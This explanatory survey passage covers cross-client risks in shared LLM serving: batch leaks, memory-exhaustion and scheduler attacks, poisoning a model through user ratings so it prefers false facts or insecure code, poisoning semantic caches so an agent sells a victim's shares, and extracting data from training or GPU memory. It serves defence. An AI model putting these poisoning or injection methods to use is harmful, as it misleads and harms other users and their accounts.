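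The checker has a rule for each kind of operation. Applying a function to a single number leaves its pair unchanged, and rearranging an array moves the pairs along with the numbers. A sum or maximum combines the pairs of all its inputs. A shared quantization scale depends on the maximum over the whole batch, so its pair covers every client, as does the pair of every activation the model divides by it. The checker also marks random values, because an operation that uses one to select data could select any of it.

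The rules err on the side of warning. If a graph adds the law firm's number to the clinic's and then subtracts it again, the checker reports a connection even though the result does not depend on that number. A warning therefore means that data might mix, while a pass proves noninterference between requests under the checker's assumptions.

### Unintended leaks in public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 repositories in Hugging Face's ONNX Community. It proved 361 files free of leaks between requests and found leaks in 269. All the leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, an operation that measures one range across the whole batch. None appears to be a deliberate attack. Küchler and colleagues thought the leak might be hard to exploit, but Foerster and colleagues have since exploited the same kind of leak in small experiments.

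The other 1,050 files received neither result. The checker needs fixed array sizes, a known batch dimension and a rule for every operation in the graph to analyse a file. Of the 630 files that got a result, 43% leaked. That proportion does not apply to models in general, because the researchers selected only 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. A leak matters only if a service running the file puts different clients' requests in one batch.

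Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check on a machine with 32 virtual processors and no GPU. A provider needs to run the check only once for each version it deploys. But each proof applies to one set of input sizes, and an attacker could design an alteration that becomes active only at another size. Küchler and colleagues therefore recommend checking every variant that will run in production.

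The checker cannot analyse models whose array sizes depend on the data or whose operations are chosen during execution. Because it examines only the graph, its result depends on the server assigning requests and returning answers correctly, on software outside the graph keeping each client's KV cache separate, and on the compiler, which translates the graph into machine instructions, adding nothing. An attacker who controlled the compiler could insert a connection between requests after the check. The checker also does not analyse timing.

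A model that passes can still change its wording when the batch grows. The graph specifies a matrix multiplication but not the order in which the GPU adds the products, and that order can depend on the batch size.

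## Delaying other clients through memory and scheduling

One client can slow another down even when the model keeps every client's data separate. All requests on a replica share the same memory and queue, so an attacker who uses up the memory or gets ahead in the queue makes other clients wait.

### Inputs that cost more to process

In 2020, researchers introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Two texts of the same length can take very different amounts of computation. A translation model splits unfamiliar words into many small tokens and may produce a longer output for them. The researchers started with random strings, altered them repeatedly and kept the ones that took longest to process. With 50-character inputs, they raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.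 They sent one text at a time, so they measured only the delay to their own requests.

The easiest way to increase a language model's computation is to make it generate a long answer. A model stops generating when it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes prompts that make the end-of-sequence token unlikely. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), these prompts made answers 2 to 13 times longer, and the answers usually reached more than 90% of the permitted length. The attacker needs the model's weights to construct these prompts. AutoDoS, which works without access to the model, reportedly increased a service's response time more than 250-fold.

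### Why a long answer mostly delays its sender

With continuous batching, a long answer occupies one place in the batch while other clients' requests enter and leave the remaining places. In the test described earlier, where 50 to 75% of requests were hostile, Wang and colleagues found that other users' TTFT rose by only 3 to 5.7%.

They also derived a limit on this delay. If the batch has B places, memory is sufficient and the load stays below 1 − 1/B of capacity, one hostile request increases other requests' average TTFT by at most

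T<sub>prefill</sub> / B

where T<sub>prefill</sub> is the time the machine needs to process the hostile prompt. For a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, that is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula. But if hostile answers took every place in the batch, the load condition would fail and everyone else would have to wait for one of them to finish.

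The 7% decoding slowdown in the same test is also too small to make a service unusable. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) treats such slowdowns as an externality that long jobs impose on short ones.

### When memory runs out

Delays spread much further once the KV cache is full. A running request keeps its memory blocks until it finishes and needs another block for every 16 tokens or so. Before vLLM admits a waiting request, it checks whether enough blocks are free. If the first request in the queue does not fit, vLLM stops looking, even if a smaller request further back would fit. Let F be the number of free blocks and *r* the number that the first waiting request needs. The whole queue then waits for as long as

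*r* > F.

On the 40 GB GPU from the earlier example, the 12 GB pool holds about 937 blocks of 16 tokens. Suppose a third client's two answers have grown to 6,800 tokens each and together hold 850 blocks. The clinic's 1,500-token note needs 94 blocks, but only 87 are free, so it waits. The law firm's 500-token question needs only 32 blocks, but it also waits because it is behind the clinic's note in the queue. Newer models store less per token, so an attacker would need more or longer answers to fill the same pool.

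Running requests can also lose their GPU memory. If a request needs another block to continue its answer and none is free, vLLM evicts the most recently admitted request and puts it back at the front of the queue. Current versions discard the evicted request's KV cache and later recompute it from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Older versions could instead copy the cache to CPU memory and back.

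An eviction can cost the attacker far less than it costs the provider. Suppose vLLM evicts the clinic's request when the summary is 150 tokens long. The machine must then process 1,650 tokens again, which takes about 0.29 seconds at the speed assumed earlier for a 13-billion-parameter model. The attacker may need only one more block of 16 tokens to cause the eviction, which would cost $0.000024 at $1.50 per million output tokens.

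In general, if the victim's text has L tokens and the attacker adds δ tokens to cause the eviction, the ratio of recovery work to triggering work grows at least in proportion to L/δ, which is about 100 in this example. For very long texts, attention takes up most of the computation, and recovery work grows with L<sup>2</sup>. Wang and colleagues present this as an upper bound on recovery work, because faster attention methods and prompt caches reduce it. The ratio also excludes the resources the attacker uses to fill the memory beforehand.

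### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues combined these effects in an attack called Fill and Squeeze. The attacker first requests long answers to fill the KV cache and block the queue, then sends smaller requests to keep memory near its limit and cause repeated evictions. The attacker pauses when memory is overfull because vLLM evicts the newest request, which might otherwise be the attacker's own.

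The researchers ran vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings on their own server and tested three models, each on one 48 GB GPU. The table gives averages for the honest requests. Each range covers two sets of hostile prompts.

| Model | TTFT without attack | TTFT during attack | Time per output token without attack | Time per output token during attack | Attacker's cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
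| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11 to 36 s | 35 ms | 182 to 194 ms | $0.42 to $0.75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 98 to 105 s | 68 ms | 159 to 244 ms | $0.46 to $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5 to 16 s | 38 ms | 90 to 158 ms | $0.86 to $0.95 |

On Qwen3-8B, honest requests waited an average of 11 seconds for a first token with one set of prompts and 36 seconds with the other, but the slowest 1% waited 400 seconds or more. The smallest attack run needed only 73 hostile requests.

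Attacks that sent prompts for long answers at fixed intervals, without tracking memory use, sometimes delayed other clients seriously too. Engorgio prompts left time to first token (TTFT) almost unchanged on all three models. But ExtendAttack, which makes a model reason at length, raised it to 13.3 seconds on the DeepSeek model, a larger increase than the weaker version of Fill and Squeeze caused. The figure of 3 to 5.7% therefore applies only while memory is still available.

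SGLang can run out of space even sooner, because it reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each admitted request. With a pool of 100,000 tokens, 25 requests for long answers are enough to reserve the whole pool while most of the memory is still empty. On SGLang, plain Engorgio prompts raised Gemma3-12B's average TTFT to 201 seconds, close to the 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze.

The attack failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where requests were limited to 8,192 tokens and answers tended to end early. It also failed when the researchers spread a model over eight GPUs without making the attack stronger, because the larger memory never filled up. Busy periods help the attacker because other clients' requests already occupy part of the memory. In a replay of real traffic, busy periods reduced the cost of the attack by 40%.

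### Reading memory load from token times

An outside client cannot see how full the KV cache is, but it can estimate this from the gaps between its own output tokens. Since each decoding step reads the whole batch's KV cache,

step time ≈ K / bandwidth + *b*

where K is the amount of KV cache in use and *b* covers the work that does not depend on it. A GPU that reads 1.5 terabytes a second takes 8 milliseconds to read a full 12 GB pool and 4 milliseconds to read half of it. The gaps give away the total load, not anyone's text.

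Wang and colleagues recorded token gaps and memory use together and found a nearly linear relationship between them when at least four requests ran at once. They then trained a small classifier to predict which of ten levels memory use was at from the gaps alone. It was right 87% of the time on their own machine.

With an industry partner, they also tried the method on a production service running a 235-billion-parameter model, observing the service without attacking it. A classifier trained on one replica was right 77% of the time there, and 68% of the time when requests alternated between two replicas. Memory use in the two-replica test never rose above 63%, so that test didn't show whether the method can recognise a nearly full cache, as the attack requires.

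The attacker also has to train the classifier on the same model and type of GPU as the target. For a closed model, it can't get the weights and usually can't get a description of the hardware. A provider can hide the gaps by holding back tokens and sending them in larger pieces, which would leave the attacker without feedback. In a test on Qwen3-8B, sending only large requests without feedback raised TTFT to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the full attack.

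### Getting ahead with a false length prediction

Serving requests in order of arrival lets a long job hold up many short ones. Some newer schedulers reduce the average wait by serving short jobs first, but they must predict how long each answer will be. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, October 2026) showed that a client can manipulate this prediction.

They attacked TRAIL, a research scheduler that predicts length from the model's internal representation of the prompt. A small network called a probe assigns a probability *p*<sub>k</sub> to each of ten ranges of length, and the prediction is

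*n̂* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> *c*<sub>k</sub>

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is a typical length for range *k*. If the probe gives a 70% chance to 50 tokens and 30% to 400, the prediction is 155 tokens. An attacker who shifts those chances to 95% and 5% reduces it to about 68, and the request moves up the queue.

To lower the predicted length, the attacker adds 20 tokens of odd-looking text to the end of its prompt, chosen with full access to the model and the probe. Across four models, this reduced the predicted length by 73 to 83% on average for a set of short instructions, but only by 7 to 33% for the opening messages of chats. The attacker may not need access to the exact target, since text optimised on a Llama model reduced a Mistral model's predictions by 59%. Text optimised on the Mistral model reduced the Llama model's predictions by only 25%.

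Dai and colleagues then ran groups of 25 requests, five of them with the added text, on a GPU with room for 16 at a time. The attacker's five requests finished 1.53 times as fast on average and moved up about 4.5 places in the order of completion, while the other 20 moved down about one place. The average completion time of those 20 barely changed, but 43% of them finished later than they would have without the attack, and the worst-affected 5% took at least 1.45 times as long. When the GPU had room for all 25 requests, only 6% of the other clients' requests finished later.

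The added text also made answers shorter, which accounted for much of the attacker's gain. A separate set of runs changed one factor at a time.

| Attacker's prompt | Length prediction | Scheduler | Attacker's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| With added text | False | Shortest predicted first | 1.43 |
| With added text | False, but unused | Order of arrival | 1.22 |
| With added text | Original | Shortest predicted first | 1.18 |
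| Original | False | Shortest predicted first | 1.10 |
| With added text, answer fixed at 512 tokens | False | Shortest predicted first | 1.05 |

With answers of fixed length, the 5% gain could have been due to chance. In a larger test with fixed lengths and the original prompts, the false prediction moved the attacker's requests forward by about one place in 25 but did not make them finish sooner. An attacker can mislead the scheduler but gains little from the queue alone.

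The attack also makes many answers worse. On the Llama model that Dai and colleagues used for scheduling, the share of answers that a judge preferred to reference answers fell from 84% to 23%. When they instead asked the model to be concise, its answers became 24 to 31% shorter and the share rose to 90.5%, so a client who only wants a quick answer would do better to ask for a short one.

Providers can make the prediction coarser. Rounding it up to a multiple of 128 tokens reduced the attacker's speedup from 1.42 to 1.25 and the slowdown for the worst-affected honest requests from 1.43 to 1.13. Setting a minimum prediction of 120 tokens reduced the speedup to 1.20 but raised the share of honest requests that finished later from 37% to 59%.

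### Limits on requests, tokens and memory

Limits on requests per minute do little against an attack that needs only 73 requests. Limits on output tokens are better, but they don't measure how much memory a client holds. At 50 milliseconds per token, an answer uses only 1,200 tokens of the client's allowance each minute. After 400 seconds it is 8,000 tokens long and takes up 6.4 GB of memory on the example machine, more than half of the pool. An attacker can also spread its requests over several accounts, so a limit works only if the provider applies it to the combined use of all accounts that one person or company controls.

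A quota on KV cache memory addresses the problem more directly. If no client can hold more than a tenth of the pool, one client cannot fill it, though ten colluding accounts can. The quota also wastes memory when few clients are active. With three busy clients, 70% of the pool would stay empty while their requests waited. A provider could relax the quota when nobody else is waiting, but would then have to evict requests to get the memory back.

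The result with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that lowering the maximum answer length would also protect the memory. Wang and colleagues consider this a poor long-term solution because customers increasingly want models to handle long documents and write long programs. Filters that reject strange-looking prompts would catch Engorgio's prompts but not the ordinary sentences that also work in Fill and Squeeze.

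### Fair queueing

Fair queueing, an idea from computer networks, gives each active client an equal share of a resource and lets other clients use any share that one leaves unused. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to language models with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. The scheduler keeps a running total for each client, adding *w*<sub>p</sub> for each input token and *w*<sub>q</sub> for each output token. Output tokens normally count for more because they take more computing resources to produce. When the batch has room, the scheduler takes the oldest request from the waiting client with the lowest total.

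If the law firm sends 1,000 requests and the clinic sends one, the law firm's total service soon exceeds the clinic's, and the scheduler serves the clinic next. When a client returns after a break, the scheduler raises that client's total to at least the lowest among the waiting clients, so an attacker cannot save up unused service for a sudden burst.

Sheng and colleagues prove that, while two clients both have requests waiting, the service they receive differs by at most

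2 × max(*w*<sub>p</sub>L, *w*<sub>q</sub>M)

where L is the longest permitted prompt and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. One of their test machines had a pool of 10,000 tokens. If an output token counts as two units and an input token as one, and prompts are no longer than 20,000 tokens, the difference is at most 40,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens. It stays below that however long the clients compete. No scheduler can guarantee a difference of less than half this amount if it never evicts requests and never leaves usable memory empty for the sake of fairness.

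For a client with nothing waiting or running, they also limit how long its next request can wait to start:

2(*n* − 1) × max(*w*<sub>p</sub>L, *w*<sub>q</sub>M) / *a*

where *n* is the number of clients and *a* is the lowest rate at which the machine delivers service. With ten clients and a rate of at least 2,000 units a second, the limit is 180 seconds. This is a worst case, and most waits should be much shorter. An attacker cannot raise the limit by sending more requests from one account, but ten extra accounts would raise it to 380 seconds and earn the attacker ten extra shares.

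Memory is the weak point of this scheme. The scheduler puts the clinic first in line, but if the clinic's request doesn't fit in memory, the scheduler stops admitting requests, just as vLLM does, and it never evicts a running answer. It adds output tokens to a client's total only once the model has generated them, so an attacker can get several requests for long answers admitted while its total is still low. Sheng and colleagues suggest adding the predicted length to the total in advance and correcting the total afterwards. The correction would limit the benefit of a false prediction.

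*Equinox* (2025) argues that token totals are an inadequate measure of fairness and proposes separate counters for the service users experience and the resources they consume. A measure that included how much memory a client holds, and for how long, would fit these attacks better. Wang and colleagues did not test fair queueing, but they expect it to remove most of the blocking that Fill and Squeeze causes, though not the slower decoding while hostile answers remain in memory.

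### Other admission rules and reserved capacity

Skip-ahead admission lets the scheduler pass over a request that does not fit and admit a smaller one behind it. In the earlier example, the law firm's question could start while the clinic's note waited. But a steady supply of small requests, which an attacker could send deliberately, could then keep the note waiting indefinitely. To prevent this, the scheduler would have to stop letting other requests pass one that had waited for a certain time.

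A provider could also change its eviction rule to choose the request that holds the most memory. This would evict the attacker's long answers more often than the clinic's summary. But honest clients with long documents would also lose their work more often, and each would have more text to recompute.

Reserved capacity fully protects a client only if it includes memory and a queue that other clients cannot use, as a private replica does. A client that buys a reserved token rate, such as Google Cloud sells, may share a KV cache with other clients. The reservation may still help if the provider gives subscribers priority when memory runs short.

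### What changes with many replicas

Fill and Squeeze assumes that clients share a memory pool without quotas, that the server admits requests in order of arrival and evicts the newest one, and that the attacker can see token timings. A small hosting firm that runs vLLM with its default settings on one GPU could easily meet all of these conditions. A large provider may have changed any of them, and its size makes the attack harder.

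If a provider has 50 replicas and assigns requests at random, the attacker must send about 3,650 requests to put an average of 73 on each. At the lowest cost in the experiments, each run would cost only about $21, but one account limited to 20 requests a minute would need three hours to send them. A typical replica at such a provider also probably has more memory than one 48 GB GPU. The attacker's timing requests may reach a different replica from the one generating its long answers, and so mislead the attacker about how full that replica's memory is. Google Cloud and OpenAI both consider load when routing requests, so honest clients' requests can often avoid a replica that is already full.

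None of these researchers tried to delay other clients on a commercial API, where a successful test would have slowed down real customers. Wang and colleagues attacked only their own server, and Dai and colleagues also used one they controlled. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) looked for valid requests that severely slow or disrupt others in the same batch, and it too tested only the researchers' own installations.

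## Reaching other clients through model updates and stored answers

The delays described in the previous section end soon after the attacker stops sending requests. A client can have a more lasting effect if the service trains on what clients send, or stores answers and returns them to other people. A plain prediction API does neither, because it runs a model with fixed weights and computes each answer afresh. But many companies that sell such APIs also run chat products that collect ratings, and many of their customers cache the model's answers.

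### Ratings that enter training

Chat products often let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. The provider can collect these ratings and periodically train the model to make well-rated answers more likely, which is called preference tuning. This seems a poor way to teach a model something false, because users choose only the prompts and ratings, while the model writes the text.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to reach other clients through model updates. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with a false statement on heads and a true one on tails. One false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The attacker then gives the false reply a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't rate a reply that never appears, and training can do little to strengthen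 one that already appears every time. In a test of the coin flip, GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, close to the ideal 50%.

Their main experiments used a training method called KTO. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let

*r* = log(π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*))

where π is the probability under the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the probability under the model at the start. KTO minimises the average of

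1 − σ(*f*β(*r* − *z*<sub>0</sub>))

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the update and *z*<sub>0</sub> measures how far the model has already moved from its starting point. After a thumbs up, this quantity falls as *r* rises, so training makes the answer more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true.

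Hillel and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, with no mention of a coin, the model chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the attack.

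The attack also worked on more harmful material. It raised the model's preference for false financial headlines from 34% to 80.7%, or to 73% when the 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. In another test, the attacker rewarded code that switches off a security check on web connections. The trained model then wrote such code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

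False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. When asked what a wag was, the model answered as it had before the attack, even after training runs with up to 2,000 hostile ratings. With 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The effect was also much smaller with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The insecure code may have been easier to plant because the model could already write it, so training only had to make it do so more often.

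A production pipeline would differ from these experiments. The researchers built a data set to represent the attacker's ratings rather than submitting any through a live service. They tested two small open models, and the attacker usually supplied a tenth of all ratings. They argue that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share, but they tested this only down to a share of about one in 100, whereas 200 hostile ratings among a million would be one in 5,000. A provider can also limit each account's influence. If it used at most five ratings per account on any topic, the attacker would need 40 accounts to get 200 counted.

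A provider may train a model on ratings from its chat product and then sell the new version through its API. An attacker could therefore affect paying API clients by submitting ratings through a free chat account. A client that stays on an older fixed version would avoid the change until it upgraded. An API whose weights never change does not have this channel.

### Models that adapt to incoming data

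Some image classifiers adjust themselves to the pictures they receive. A model trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes in fog, partly because fog shifts the model's internal values away from their usual range. Many image models contain normalisation layers that replace each value *x* with

(*x* − μ) / *s*

where μ is a mean and *s* a standard deviation. An ordinary service keeps the μ and *s* measured during training. With test-time adaptation, the software can recompute them from the current batch, which removes much of the shift. Some methods also update the model's weights, using the new pictures without any labels.

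Every picture in the batch now affects the result for every other. Suppose a batch contains 20 pictures, and at one point in the network the 19 honest ones have an average value of 1. If the attacker's picture has a value of 21 there, the mean of the batch is

(19 × 1 + 21) / 20 = 2.

A value of 1.5 in an honest client's picture would have been above the mean but is now below it, so its normalised value changes from positive to negative. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, which would erase that feature of the picture. A shared quantization scale has a similar effect but changes only the rounding.

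*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) used this dependence to change predictions for unaltered pictures. When malicious pictures made up 5% of a batch (ten in a batch of 200, for example), targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the software keeps between batches. If it keeps nothing, the attacker can affect only clients in the same batch. If it keeps a running average in which each new batch counts for a tenth, about half of the attacker's effect on that average remains after seven more batches. Changes to the weights can last until the operator resets them.

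An API client would not normally see other clients' pictures, which limits how precisely it can design an attack. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) therefore defines a more realistic test, in which the attacker and honest users query the same adapting model but the attacker must make its malicious pictures from separate data. The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the honest users' pictures.

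An API with fixed weights and fixed normalisation statistics does not have this channel. Language models are also less exposed, because they usually normalise each token separately. A provider that wants a model to adapt could keep separate statistics for each client, but the model would then have little data to adapt to when a client sends only a few pictures.

### Stored answers for similar questions

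Unlike a prompt cache, which reuses only computation, a semantic cache stores the finished answer and returns it when somebody asks a similar question. It compares questions through an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, or vectors. If E(*k*) is the vector of a stored question and E(*q*) that of a new one, the cache computes the cosine of the angle between them:

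cos(E(*k*), E(*q*)) = E(*k*) · E(*q*) / (|E(*k*)| |E(*q*)|).

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If the cosine reaches a threshold τ, the cache returns the stored answer and the language model never processes the new question. GPTCache, a widely used open-source program, sets the threshold at 0.8 by default.

Similar questions can need different answers, so these caches make mistakes even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site with a threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches paired prompts that could share an answer. Suppose a stored answer is right for a fraction *a* of all incoming questions, and the cache returns it for a fraction *h*. The share of wrong answers among those matches is then at least

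1 − *a*/*h*.

If a stored answer is correct for 10% of questions but the cache returns it for 15%, at least a third of those responses are wrong.

An attacker can create such a mismatch deliberately. In one example from *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the attacker asks, "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" The model uses the suggested year and answers that he died on April 12, 1945, and the cache stores this answer. Another client then asks, "What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell?" The cosine similarity between the two questions is 0.974, above the threshold of 0.90, so the second client receives the false date. The attacker needed only one ordinary request and no access to the cache.

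### Poisoning commercial semantic caches

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, tried cache poisoning on GPTCache and on semantic caches from AWS, Azure and Alibaba. Their simplest method is to send the target question followed by an instruction, such as one to introduce a little-known brand. The attacker's text contains the whole target question, so its embedding stays close to the original's. On GPTCache, 95.7% of reworded versions of the target question also returned the poisoned answer, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the victim's exact words. Other harmful answers in their threat model include telling a parent that aspirin is safe for a child.

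Zhang, Liu and colleagues went further in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) and made unrelated texts collide. They start with a malicious instruction and search automatically for a suffix that moves its embedding towards that of the victim's question. The attacker can run the search on a public embedding model and needs the target service only to confirm the result, for example by checking whether an answer comes back unusually fast.

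The table compares the two studies. Wu and colleagues counted how often the target question returned the attacker's answer, while Zhang and colleagues counted how often it matched the attacker's entry.

| Semantic cache | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 82% | 80.6% |
| Azure | 89% | 88.3% |
| Alibaba | 87% | Not tested |
| GPTCache | 88% | 86.9% |

These figures show that the commercial software is vulnerable, but not how long an attack would last on a busy service. Wu and colleagues simulated the other users' traffic, which came to about two requests a second with 500 users. On the cloud services, stored answers expired after ten seconds, so the attacker would have to plant the false answer at least 8,640 times a day to keep it in place. After each expiry, an honest user might ask the question first and fill the cache with a correct answer. The attacker would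 then have to wait for that answer to expire, unless the service offers an option, as GPTCache does, to skip the lookup but still store the result.

The attack on unrelated texts also works better when the attacker's embedding model is more like the target's. A suffix optimised on one of four public models matched the victim's question in 92 to 94% of cases when the target used the same model, and in 50 to 87% when the target used a different one.

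The consequences can be worse when a semantic cache serves an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker caused a financial agent to cache an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a victim later asked about market news, the question matched that entry, and the agent sold shares from the victim's account.

A semantic cache sits in front of the model, so even a model with fixed weights can have one. AWS, Azure and Alibaba offer it as a component that customers add to their own applications, and a plain prediction API does not include it. The people at risk are therefore mainly users of the same application, or customers of a relay that puts such a cache in front of the models it resells.

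### Keeping false answers out of the cache

Giving each user a separate semantic cache stops one user from poisoning another's answers, but it removes most of the savings because one person rarely asks the same question twice. Sharing a cache only within an organisation would preserve some reuse if employees often ask the same things. More elaborate defences keep the cache shared and try to detect false matches.

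Wu and colleagues use a small language model to measure how surprising a stored answer is as a reply to the new question. In their tests, this caught 81 to 100% of poisoned answers, and 82 to 93% of the answers it flagged were poisoned. It works less well for questions of opinion, because a poisoned answer that recommends an obscure virtual-reality headset may look natural.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a stored answer by comparing its opening with the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer written by a small model. The paper reports that almost no attacks succeeded and that the cache kept over 90% of its benefit for honest users. It also proves that the method detects attacks with high probability if the false answer differs substantially from the true one and the difference appears in the opening tokens. A false answer with one wrong date may not meet those conditions.

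*Similarity Is Not Validity* proposes a check on the stored question instead. A poisoned question usually contains extra text that steers the answer, so removing that text should bring it closer to the honest question. Let D(*k*) be the set of shortened versions of the stored question *k*. The gain from deletion is

DG(*k*, *q*) = max<sub>*s* ∈ D(*k*)</sub> cos(E(*s*), E(*q*)) − cos(E(*k*), E(*q*)).

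Deleting "1945?" from the question about Blackwell raises the cosine similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, whereas a genuine paraphrase usually becomes less similar when it loses words. Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" can also raise the similarity, so the cache rejects a match only if the deleted text also seems to have influenced the stored answer. That condition is met here because "1945" also appears in the stored answer.

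*Similarity Is Not Validity* compared several defences after setting each to reject about 5% of honest matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked.

| Defence | Hint worked into the question | False answer added to the question | Instruction with optimised suffix | Time added per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
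| Secret text added before embedding | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | Not reported |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Deletion check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 ms |

Almost every defence easily blocked the optimised suffixes. Secret text looks more effective here than in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where it reduced the match rate by at most 21 percentage points. However, the comparison also reset the similarity threshold, and a higher threshold alone blocked 95.5% of the entries with optimised suffixes. LaCache's poor results on the other two attacks are consistent with its assumptions, since a short factual answer can begin the same way whether it is true or false.

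The people who designed the deletion check also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. They did try to defeat the check with an attacker who knew the victim's exact question and optimised against it. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without a defence. The check also relies on the cache storing everything the attacker wrote. Some services store only the last message of a conversation, so an attacker could put the misleading instruction in an earlier message, where the check would miss it.

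### Client data that enters training

Training on conversations can also leak information from one client to another. If a provider trains on the clinic's note, the model may memorise part of it. The law firm could then send the beginning of the note and ask the model to continue. Unlike text in a prompt cache, a memorised passage can appear in the model's reply, and it stays available until the provider replaces the model.

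Exact recovery requires the model to give each correct next token a very high probability. At 0.99 per token, it will produce a 50-token passage exactly with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%. An attacker can repeat the request, but must still recognise which continuation is real.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted varying amounts of text from books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, despite the companies' safeguards. They used a different set-up for each model and measured success by the long passages shared by the output and the book. This shows that commercial models can reproduce training text, but the result may not extend to a clinic's note, which might appear in the training data only once, whereas famous books appear in many copies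 and quotations.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) examines a case closer to client data. Diffusion language models can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so an attacker who knows the answer to a prompt can ask the model to fill in the prompt. In one experiment, the paper fine-tunes models on pairs of prompts and answers to test whether private prompts can be recovered this way. This fine-tuning directly trains the models to predict the words of the prompt as well as those of the answer.

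Claims of memorisation need a control because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, capable models will repeat almost any text already in the prompt, whether or not they trained on it. The paper therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. To test whether a model has memorised the clinic's notes, the clinic would likewise need to compare them with invented notes in the same style. Otherwise it might mistake the predictable wording of a medical form for a leak.

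Once a provider stops updating a model's weights, a client's new requests cannot reach other clients through training, but the model keeps anything it had already memorised from earlier clients.

Whether a client's text enters training depends largely on which product the client uses. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, though it may train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would ask consumer users whether it could train on their chats, a change that excluded API customers. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API allowed Google to use prompts from the unpaid service, but not the paid one, to improve its products. Under terms like these, a clinic that sends its notes only through a paid API keeps them out of training by default, but a note that an employee pastes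 into a personal chat account may be used for training.

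## Shared hardware and serving software beneath the model

Most attacks on shared hardware require the attacker to run a program on the same machine or upload a model that the provider runs there, not just send requests. Cloud companies sell such access by renting out single GPUs in a larger server, letting several customers take turns on one GPU, and hosting models that customers supply. If a provider runs its prediction API on machines like these, the clinic's note may be processed on the same machine as a stranger's program.

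None of the levels of assumption given earlier includes running code on the provider's machine, because no plain prediction API offers it. An ordinary client could run code there only through a fault in the serving software.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

A GPU program keeps data it is working on in local memory, a small, fast store on the chip. *LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) found that some GPUs do not clear this memory between programs, so the next program can read what the last one left. The attacker needs permission to run GPU programs on the same machine, but not administrator rights, and can copy the data with a program shorter than ten lines.

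Trail of Bits used the flaw to follow another user's conversation with a seven-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. Each run of the attacking program could copy about 5.5 MB, which added up to about 181 MB per query. The attacker first uses stolen fragments of the weights to work out which public model the victim is running, and downloads a copy. It then waits for the model's last layer, which computes

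scores = W × *x*

where W is a table of weights and *x* is the model's internal representation of the text so far. W takes up about 128 MB, too much to steal, but the attacker already has it. The vector *x* takes up only about 4 KB and fits in local memory whole. With both, the attacker can repeat the multiplication and find the victim's next token. A few tokens came out twice, wrong or not at all, mostly because the two programs did not alternate evenly, but the answer stayed readable.

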